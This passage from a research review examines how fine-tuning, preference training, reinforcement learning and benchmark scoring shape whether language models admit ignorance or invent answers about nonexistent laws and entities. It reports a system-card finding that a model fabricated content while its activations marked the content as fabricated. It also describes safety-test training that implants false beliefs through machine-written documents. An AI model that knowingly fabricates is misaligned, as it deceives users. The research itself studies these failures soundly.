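The other reason is that the labels go out of date during training. Developers write them by testing the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on questions and answers makes a model better at recalling what it learned in pretraining. After some fine-tuning, the model in the example might answer Punta Gorda eight times out of ten, yet its label in the training set would still be "I don't know". To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts it already knew well. Among exam questions where the model had given the right answer a probability below 50%, that probability rose for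 69%. Some of these increases may have been too small to change the label, so 69% is an upper limit on the share of labels that went out of date.

To fix this, they run this practice training first and drop any question on which the model improves. From the rest, they keep the right answers the model is most certain about and replace the wrong answers it is least certain about with "I don't know". This should reduce the number of conflicting labels, but it also leaves out confident mistakes like Benedict, where a user most needs the model to decline. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds the training set from the model's internal beliefs to try to reduce both excessive refusals and fabrication.

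Training a model to refuse for one reason can also make it refuse for another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer, and varied the order. Models that had the safety training first lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers, while those that had the knowledge training first avoided both losses and still learned to refuse in both situations. Developers who add "I don't know" examples to a finished chat model, which has already had safety training, are using the order that did worse.

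A model trained to decline questions about invented names may learn what the names look like instead of checking whether it knows them. If all the invented examples resemble "Treaty of Vellmoor", it can do well in training by declining any question that contains a coined word. That rule would miss the invented Rural Ladder Safety Act, which is made of ordinary words, and might reject a real place with an odd-looking name. The results for "Bergadena" add to the concern. If new facts about Bergadena can disturb what a model knows about real cities with similar names, learning to decline questions about Bergadena could plausibly make it decline questions about those cities too.

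R-Tuning is less prone to this problem because its training questions were not built around invented names. Even so, the questions the models got wrong tended to contain less predictable text in 13 of 15 combinations of model and training set, and the difference was more than tenfold for one model on exam questions. A model could learn to be unsure about any strange wording, which would help with coined names but do little for a plausible name made of common words. Developers could check for this by training on names made by one method and testing on names made by another, with obscure real names in both sets.

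### How few examples it takes

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* estimates how much each example in a fine-tuning set affects a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. In one example it lists as harmful, the user asks whether Aquaria's "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala" are similar music "or not something you know", and the target reply confidently compares the two. In a helpful example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the target reply explains that it can't supply one for a fictional character.

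Deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting replies worked much better. Rewriting 2.5% of them, chosen for their estimated influence, changed how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters abstained on unanswerable questions. The models abstained more often when the new replies were abstentions and less often when they were answers. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen replies had a smaller effect.

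A fine-tuning set may contain very few replies that abstain, and human writers or other models may have written them without information about which entities the model being trained would recognise. The confident comparison of "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala" could be accurate and still teach a small model to answer confidently about entities it doesn't recognise.

### Side effects of documents about false things

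Fine-tuning can also affect whether a model recognises invented things. Sutradhar and Roger study methods that researchers use in safety tests to make models act on false beliefs. The usual method is to train a model on thousands of machine-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false statement as true, such as "Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995".

They compared two versions of this training on Qwen3-8B. For the single-fact version, they trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false statement. For the prompt-conditioned version, they trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand statements, most of them false. Each document followed a prompt that contained its statement in a marked field, and the model learned to predict only the document. They intended the model to accept whatever the field contained and otherwise behave as before.

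Sutradhar and Roger then used the real-or-fictional probability test on 24 invented entities, each matched with a real one of the same type, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine and the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy. Separation is the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for the invented ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 means that the model doesn't distinguish the two groups.

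| Model | Probability of "real": real entities | Probability of "real": invented entities | Separation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.848 to 0.995 |
| Single-fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.534 to 0.705 |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.755 to 0.916 |

The whole fall came from the models accepting invented things more often, since they remained just as confident about real ones. The single-fact result is striking because each model had trained on only one false statement, often about a real company or person, but became more likely to treat unrelated invented rivers and minerals as real. The prompt-conditioned model's smaller fall is less certain because its interval overlaps with the original model's.

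The training seems to have mainly affected how models treat names they had no information about, such as orrenite. The models already had plenty of information that Hogwarts is fictional, and scores for famous fictional things like it rose only from 0.002 to 0.063 in the single-fact models. A general preference for the word "real" should have raised these scores more, so it probably doesn't explain the change. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no clear decline, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

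The test measures which things a model labels as real, not how often it would describe an invented thing to a user. But if the model has become worse at recognizing invented names, it will be harder to train it later to decline to describe them.

The comparison doesn't establish that the marked field protected the prompt-conditioned model. That model was also trained on far fewer documents about each statement, some documents about true facts, and ordinary requests with replies from the original model. These requests were part of the 5.6% of its training examples in chat form. They seem to have mattered, since a version trained on documents alone accepted false statements 56% of the time even when the prompt didn't contain them.

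## How RLHF and later reinforcement learning change the willingness to abstain

Reinforcement learning makes a model's replies more likely when they score well, so "I have not heard of that law" becomes more common only if it scores better than the model's other replies. RLHF and later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can both discourage abstention, but for different reasons.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

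Suppose raters compare two replies to a question about the Rural Ladder Safety Act. One describes annual inspections, and in the other the model says it doesn't recognise the name. Raters who don't look up the Act see only one reply that answers the question, and perhaps 60% of them prefer it.

Developers usually convert such comparisons into rewards by assuming that the difference between two replies' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Here that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. They then train the chat model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the version they started with. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best trade-off between the two is

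new odds of describing the Act = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that described the Act 30% of the time before this training would do so 96% of the time afterwards. If 60% of raters had instead preferred the answer that admitted ignorance, the share would fall from 30% to less than 1%.

Training may stop well short of this optimum, and real reward models are imperfect, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can make a model much more or much less likely to abstain. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which many open models use, has the same optimum but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

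### What raters and reward models prefer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for a bias against expressions of doubt in the comparisons used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Raters did dislike doubt slightly, since it appeared in 4.5% of the replies they chose and 5.0% of those they rejected. They did not favour emphasis, as expressions such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in rejected replies.

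The reward model's scores differed far more, averaging 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for doubtful ones such as "I think it's". The researchers scored these openings without any answer attached, so the figures may exaggerate the penalty on a complete reply. In a separate experiment, 25 people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. A model that drops its hedges will therefore sound certain to most users, even without emphatic wording.

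Newer reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the OpenAssistant model and four more recent ones by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right and wrong answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Their accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer included the hedge.

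A preference for long replies can't explain this, because several of the newer reward models penalised length. Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each reward model's activations that corresponded to hedging. The models then scored plain answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and scored hedged answers higher where they had not. They apparently had some usable information about their own uncertainty, which a general bias against hedging had obscured.

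The bias also applies to confidence that a model states outright. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical replies, and the reward models favoured the higher score whether or not raters had originally chosen the reply.

None of these tests compared a made-up description with a clear "I have not heard of it". A hedged answer still attempts to answer the question, and a reward model could penalize hedging without penalizing a plain admission of ignorance.

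Preferences for agreeable replies could also affect how models answer questions about invented laws. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines and found that post-training made models agree more with views the user had stated. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a view rose most sharply at DPO, from 19 to 42 points. A user who writes that the Rural Ladder Safety Act is a good law also presupposes that the Act exists, so a model that agrees accepts both the opinion and the presupposition.

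### Confidence after preference training

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became much less so after further training. A likely reason is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning push a model to match the frequencies in its training text, while preference training rewards the preferred reply, so a model can get more reward by producing that reply every time.

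*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found the base and supervised versions better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the loss of calibration came with DPO.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their finished chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as near-certain if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. Near-certain wrong answers were 10 to 35 times more common in the chat versions. Part of that increase arises because the chat versions were near-certain two to four times as often, whether right or wrong. The table adjusts for this by giving the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, calculated from the counts in *The Alignment Paradox*:

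| Model | Near-certain answers: base | Near-certain answers: chat | Share wrong: base | Share wrong: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 5,499 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 6,908 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 5,592 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 5,326 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 8,788 | 4% | 23% |

The chat format accounts for some of the change. When Huang and colleagues gave three chat models the same bare prompts as the base models, errors made with near certainty were still 4 to 14 times more common than in the base versions. These multiples are unreliable, since the increase for Qwen3 8B is 35-fold in one of their comparisons and 10-fold in another.

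They also score replies by checking for the right answer, so a confident "I don't know" would count as an error. This probably affected few cases, because their blind audits found that the share of genuine hallucinations was above 98.6%.

Repeating the question exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday, but it would not expose most of the chat models' near-certain errors. For 68% of them, ten further attempts all produced the same false answer.

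### When preference training raises abstention

Abstention rose during preference training in two sets of checkpoints. *AbstentionBench* tested the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1. Abstention on unanswerable questions tended to improve during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO for most kinds of question. The main exception was questions that left out necessary details, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that DPO increased both refusals and the number of claims supported by the evidence in OLMo 3 7B.

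These results are consistent with the loss of calibration, because a model can decline more questions and also become overconfident in the answers it still gives. They contradict any claim that preference training always makes models less willing to abstain. The effect presumably depends on the content of the comparisons, as it does in the 60-to-40 calculation, but neither study varied the comparisons to test this.

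Written principles could work the same way. If developers tell a judging model to prefer "I don't recognise that law" to an invented description, the reward will favour abstention. Askell and colleagues ask for this sort of honesty in Claude's constitution, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates how such a principle affects answers to questions about invented names.

### Why a reward for right answers drives out "I don't know"

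In the simplest form of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

A common training method, GRPO, samples several replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model answers a question about the date of a real law eight times:

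| Reply | Number | Reward | Difference from the average of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Wrong date | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training makes the right date more likely and discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong date.

If the law is invented, no date can be right, so all eight replies earn 0. Since no reply differs from the average, the model learns nothing from the question. This reward never directly teaches a model to make up a date for the Rural Ladder Safety Act, but a model that has learned never to abstain on answerable questions may generalise and stop abstaining on unanswerable ones too.

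The habit of answering is also hard to reverse. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that the average push on a choice between two kinds of reply is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability of one of them. This product is 0.25 when a model answers 50% of the time and about 0.01 when it answers 99% of the time, so a reward that favoured abstention would push only about a twenty-fifth as hard in the second case. If the model never writes "I don't know", the push is zero because there are no abstentions to reinforce.

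Rewarding abstention brings a different risk, which is that the model stops answering questions it could get right. Bottman and Oblomkov gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a fixed reward for "I don't know" on school mathematics problems. Before this training, it was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so they predicted that it would keep answering as long as "I don't know" earned less than 70% of the reward for a right answer. No run below that threshold collapsed into abstention. When the reward was high enough, the model answered at most a fifth of the problems, although it had been able to solve most of them. A fixed reward seems to change a model's general willingness to answer more than it teaches the model which questions to decline.

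The choice of reward also affects how confident models say they are. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several ways of scoring answers and found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how such a reward affects abstention. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only correct answers earned a reward.

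Refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, before training and 8% afterward. The lack of an option to decline can't explain the fall, because the model was invited to abstain throughout.

In one example, Song and colleagues took a problem about consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, one of which has been erased, and deleted the words "starting with 1". This left too little information to identify the missing number, but the trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Inventing a condition to make a problem solvable is similar to inventing a clause to give a law contents.

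They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The table compares refusal rates after training with and without this change. SelfAware is a set of factual questions without known answers, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | UMWP: standard | UMWP: with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware: standard | SelfAware: with 10% unanswerable |
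|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The smallest model needed more examples, and declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when such questions made up 30% of its training set. Replacing only 1% of the problems had little effect on any model. On four sets of answerable mathematics problems, the 10% mix changed accuracy by 5 percentage points or less. On a fifth set, with only 40 problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points.

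Because training on mathematics also changed the models' replies to factual questions, Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the 1,032 factual questions was answerable, so the refusals could reflect general caution. The mathematics results are better evidence that the models abstain selectively, because the models still solved most of the problems they could solve before.

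Some of the training examples also rewarded unnecessary refusals. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of the sample they checked by hand were not properly unanswerable.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward that discourages blanket refusal. On an unanswerable problem, a model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. This suits a problem with a deleted condition better than a question about an invented law, because a careful reader can see that a number is missing from the problem, but nothing in the words "Rural Ladder Safety Act" shows that the Act doesn't exist. Training on incomplete math problems might therefore do little for invented names, which neither study tested.

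### What AbstentionBench shows about reasoning

*AbstentionBench* tests 20 models on a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets and including more than 35,000 that are unanswerable. Its best-known result is that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. The researchers got that figure by comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from.

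Developers trained both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models. The 24% figure is therefore evidence about imitating a reasoning model and only indirectly about reinforcement learning. The Tülu checkpoints are a more direct test. Abstention improved through the two earlier stages, then fell in the final stage, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. The researchers found consistent results in the 70B version.

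Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. It often expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't state this. Similarly, a model can recognise that a name is unfamiliar and still describe it.

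The researchers also wrote a system prompt describing when a model should not answer. It raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing unnecessary refusals. The researchers doubt that the prompt repairs the models' ability to reason about uncertainty. But if it can make models abstain more often, and mostly when they should, the models must already have been able to identify many of those questions. The prompt seems to have lowered their readiness to answer, which training had raised.

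### Evidence in the other direction

Longer reasoning doesn't always increase fabrication. GPT-OSS 20B seemed to fabricate less about invented terms at a higher reasoning setting, and reasoning made models more accurate on questions with false presuppositions. A model that reasons about whether a law exists may detect that the name is unfamiliar. Whether it then abstains probably depends on what its training rewarded, which could explain why reasoning helps some models and not others.

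Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make models less reliable on facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, a higher share of OLMo 3 7B's claims were supported after this stage than before it. Tülu, however, got worse at abstaining after a stage of the same name. The studies measured different things and the two developers used different training data, so knowing that a model went through reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict the result.

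Some developers have also made large improvements between models. Arena reports that on BullshitBench, Claude Opus 4.1 clearly pushed back on 43% of the nonsense questions, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 91%. Arena suggests that specific training choices explain Anthropic's lead, which is plausible, but the scores don't show which choices those were.

Finished models differ in their pretraining text, their size and every later stage of training. Developers may also repeat stages, as Meta did with supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Llama 3.1, or add examples written to address a known weakness. If a newer Claude rejects more false premises, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is better knowledge or a reward for disagreeing. Song and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but those models also differ from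 their predecessors in more than their reasoning training.

Comparing checkpoints removes many of these differences because each version starts from the previous one. The comparison still measures the combined effect of a whole training stage, including its method, data and length. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to change only the reward. Song and colleagues came close when they replaced a tenth of the problems and rewarded refusals on the replacements. Huang and colleagues offer similar evidence for preference training. When they limited how far DPO could widen the gap between preferred and rejected replies, Mistral 7B's near-certain errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

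### False premises and missing inputs in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic included separate tests for false premises and for "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, gives these results for false premises:

| Model | Honest replies to false premises |
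|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% |

Anthropic had made the test harder than in earlier cards, so these figures can't be compared with older ones. The best of the three models failed one time in five.

An input hallucination is a false statement about what the user supplied. If someone asks for a summary of an attached report but forgets to attach it, a model might summarise a report it never received. The missing report is similar to an invented law, except that the model can check its input for the report.

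Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. The result comes from about 4,100 automated investigations, in which other models drew it into varied conversations and a judge scored its behaviour. The card's honesty section reports results from AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models must answer without searching the web, but has no separate test of false premises.

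Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on that test than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, the share right minus the share wrong, was 0.57, which was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Models with the same net score can abstain at very different rates. For example, a model would score 0.57 if it got 70% right and 13% wrong and declined the other 17%, or if it got 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong and never declined.

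A model can therefore lead on such a score while often guessing when it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the overall AA-Omniscience index but 15th on the measure of how often models decline instead of giving a wrong answer.

The September card also reports that Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into words to examine conversations its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one group of cases, the model made something up while its activations represented the content as fabricated. Anthropic chose these conversations for their bad behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But they suggest that some fabrications in a 2026 model occur because it fails to act on information it already has, which rewards for abstaining could in principle correct.

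## What calibration requires when the thing may not exist

Rewarding abstention helps only if the model learns which questions to decline, and that depends on how confident it should be before it answers. If a user asks for the date of the Rural Ladder Safety Act, the Act may not exist, and if it does, the model may have the wrong date.

Let *e* be the probability that the law exists and *r* the probability that the model's date is right if it does. No date is right for a law that doesn't exist, so the probability that the date is right is *e* × *r*. If the model gives the law a 0.2 chance of existing and its date a 0.5 chance of being right in that case, it should give the date a 0.1 chance of being right overall.

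Another model might give the law a probability of 1 of existing but its date only a 0.1 chance of being right if the law exists, so that *e* is 1 and *r* is 0.1. Overall, its date also has a 0.1 chance of being right, but the two models should reply differently. The first should say that it doesn't recognise the law, and the second that it knows the law but not the year. If both said only "10% confident", the user couldn't tell the two cases apart. A well-calibrated model needs accurate values for both *e* and *r*. About a fifth of the laws to which it gives a 20% chance of existing should exist, and among real laws, about half of the dates to which it gives a 50% chance should be correct.

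### When a guess is worth making

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 10% chance of guessing right averages 0.1 by guessing and 0 by abstaining. The scoring therefore favors guessing, as does the same reward in training.

Suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points. With a chance *p* of being right, a guess averages *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants models to answer only when their chance of being right is above some threshold *t* should therefore set *L* at *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3, and guessing the law's date averages 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6, well below the 0 for abstaining.

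In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating this threshold and penalty in each test question. Their preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. In their 2026 version, they mostly use an equivalent rule, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention earns *t* points.

An invented law also allows a reply that an ordinary factual question does not, which is to deny that the law exists. If *e* is 0.2, the denial has a 0.8 chance of being right. The table gives the average score of each reply, assuming that the tester counts a correct denial as a right answer:

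| Reply | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| "There is no such law" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| "I have not heard of it" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denying that the law exists looks attractive at moderate penalties only because *e*, the probability that it exists, is so low, and the right value of *e* depends on who is asking. Suppose 10% of real laws and 90% of invented ones are unfamiliar to a model. If users ask about 1,000 laws and 10 are invented, 99 real laws and 9 invented ones will be unfamiliar, so an unfamiliar law has a 92% chance of being real. In a test where half of the laws are invented, an unfamiliar law has a 10% chance of being real.

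A model that is well calibrated for ordinary users will appear to accept names too readily in a test full of invented ones, and a model tuned on such a test may tell users that real laws don't exist. "I have not heard of it" is a safe response in both settings. The model is unlikely to give the correct date of an unfamiliar law even if the law is real, so it gives up few correct answers by declining.

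### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score below a fair reply with some made-up content. If a developer adds a good hallucination test, a model that abstains still loses points on the other ten.

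To show the cost, Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from a set called SimpleQA. They then added a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, and it abstained if they didn't. These percentages follow from their published scores, and may be off by a point because of rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Declined with safeguard |
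|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, a tradeoff most users would welcome. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four models lower for this tradeoff.

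Models also did better when the question stated the scoring rule. When a wrong answer counted as −1, GPT-5's average score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the rule makes the safeguard worth adopting at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, however, the rule is never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points at zero are therefore evidence for comparing answers and don't show that abstaining helps.

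A larger objection is that the argument shows that a developer chasing these scores would prefer a model that guesses, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that pursuit. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Song and colleagues provide better evidence: abstention collapsed when they trained models on a reward for right answers alone. Their finding is about training rewards, though, and leaderboards affect models only to the extent that developers build those rewards, or choose between models, with leaderboards in mind.

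The proof also assumes that every question has an answer that would score 1. "When was the Rural Ladder Safety Act passed?" has no such answer because the Act is invented, so a model that was sure of this would gain nothing by guessing. Right-or-wrong marking encourages a made-up date only if the model thinks the Act might be real or has learned a general habit of answering.

A third difficulty is that real users rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the right penalty for an error varies, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when told the penalty and still have to guess it in ordinary conversation.

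### What the AA-Omniscience figures measure

Some widely reported tests do penalise errors, including *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A grading model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. In the net score, a wrong answer cancels out a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Models are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

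The test's "hallucination rate" has a particular meaning:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, not among all the answers it gave. The questions come from authoritative sources about real things, so the measure does not cover invented entities.

In October 2026 the test's publisher removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the new figures can't be compared with older ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The other numbers in this table follow from those four:

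| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly and guessed at most of the rest. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point per error, which would make the two models almost level, at 57 and 56.

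Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on that page, at 4%. Later in November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the new GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good calibration, because a model can get one by refusing to answer. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. The net score has a milder form of the same problem. A model that declined every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked fourth of 36 in 2025. The same score would be far from the top now.

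The rate can even fall when a model gets worse. A model that answers 60 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it starts declining 30 of the questions it used to get right, the rate drops to 20/70, or 29%, although it makes as many errors as before and gives half as many right answers.

The test also doesn't require models to report their confidence, which is what calibration is about. In one example from its grading instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. This is reasonable for a factual test, but it gives no credit for a well-judged guess that the model presents as a guess.

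### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule headed "Express uncertainty". Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI ranks correct answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should be "calibrated" and avoid conveying more confidence than it has.

OpenAI's ranking and calibration would both rule out a confident date for the Rural Ladder Safety Act, but neither sets how confident a model must be before it answers. The ranking fits any penalty above zero for wrong answers, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%. Calibration alone doesn't supply a threshold either. "There is a 10% chance that Congress passed it in 1994" could be perfectly calibrated, but a user who wanted the date would be better off hearing that the model doesn't recognise the law.

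### Scoring an opinion without judging it

This arithmetic can't directly score an opinion such as "It's a good law", because an opinion has no right answer. Scoring opinions by how many raters agree with them would reward popular ones, even when they are about laws that don't exist.

An opinion about a law implies that the speaker knows the law, and a tester can score that implication. Suppose again that the law has a 0.2 chance of existing and that, if it does, the model has a 0.5 chance of knowing its main provisions. The model then has a 0.1 chance of having any basis for its opinion, but "It's a good law" implies that it certainly has one.

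A tester could measure this by collecting a model's unqualified opinions on a few hundred laws, some invented, and asking in a separate conversation what each law does. An opinion would score 1 if the law exists and the description is roughly correct, and would lose *L* points otherwise. Declining to give one would score 0. The threshold is then the same as for dates, and the tester doesn't have to judge whether the opinion is good. The method also catches neutral refusals that invent a controversy, because calling a law contested implies knowing that people have argued about it.

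Deciding how much knowledge an opinion needs is difficult. Many people have reasonable views on balanced budgets without knowing whether the budget is balanced, so a strict standard would exclude opinions worth having. For opinions about a law, requiring only that the law exists and that the speaker knows its general subject would be enough to identify pseudo-opinions.

### The conditional reply

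A model can avoid that implication by making its opinion of the Act conditional on the Act doing what its name suggests. Survey respondents apparently made the same kind of inference about the Monetary Control Act without stating it. When the model states the inference, the user can see both the guess about the law's contents and the attitude behind the opinion, and can correct one without discarding the other.

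A conditional statement should be scored like a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Logic usually counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true, which would let a model say anything about an invented law without being marked wrong. Take "If the Act exists, Congress passed it in 1994", with the earlier numbers and a penalty of 3. The bet is off 80% of the time, and the average score is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 3), or −0.2. If *r* were 0.9 instead, the average would be 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 3), or +0.12. The chance that the law exists changes the size of the average score but not whether it is above zero. The condition allows for doubt about whether the law exists, but not for doubt about the date, so a model that is guessing at the date shouldn't give it even conditionally.

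For an opinion, the equivalent check is consistency. A tester can ask about safety rules for farm ladders without mentioning any Act and see whether the model gives the same view.

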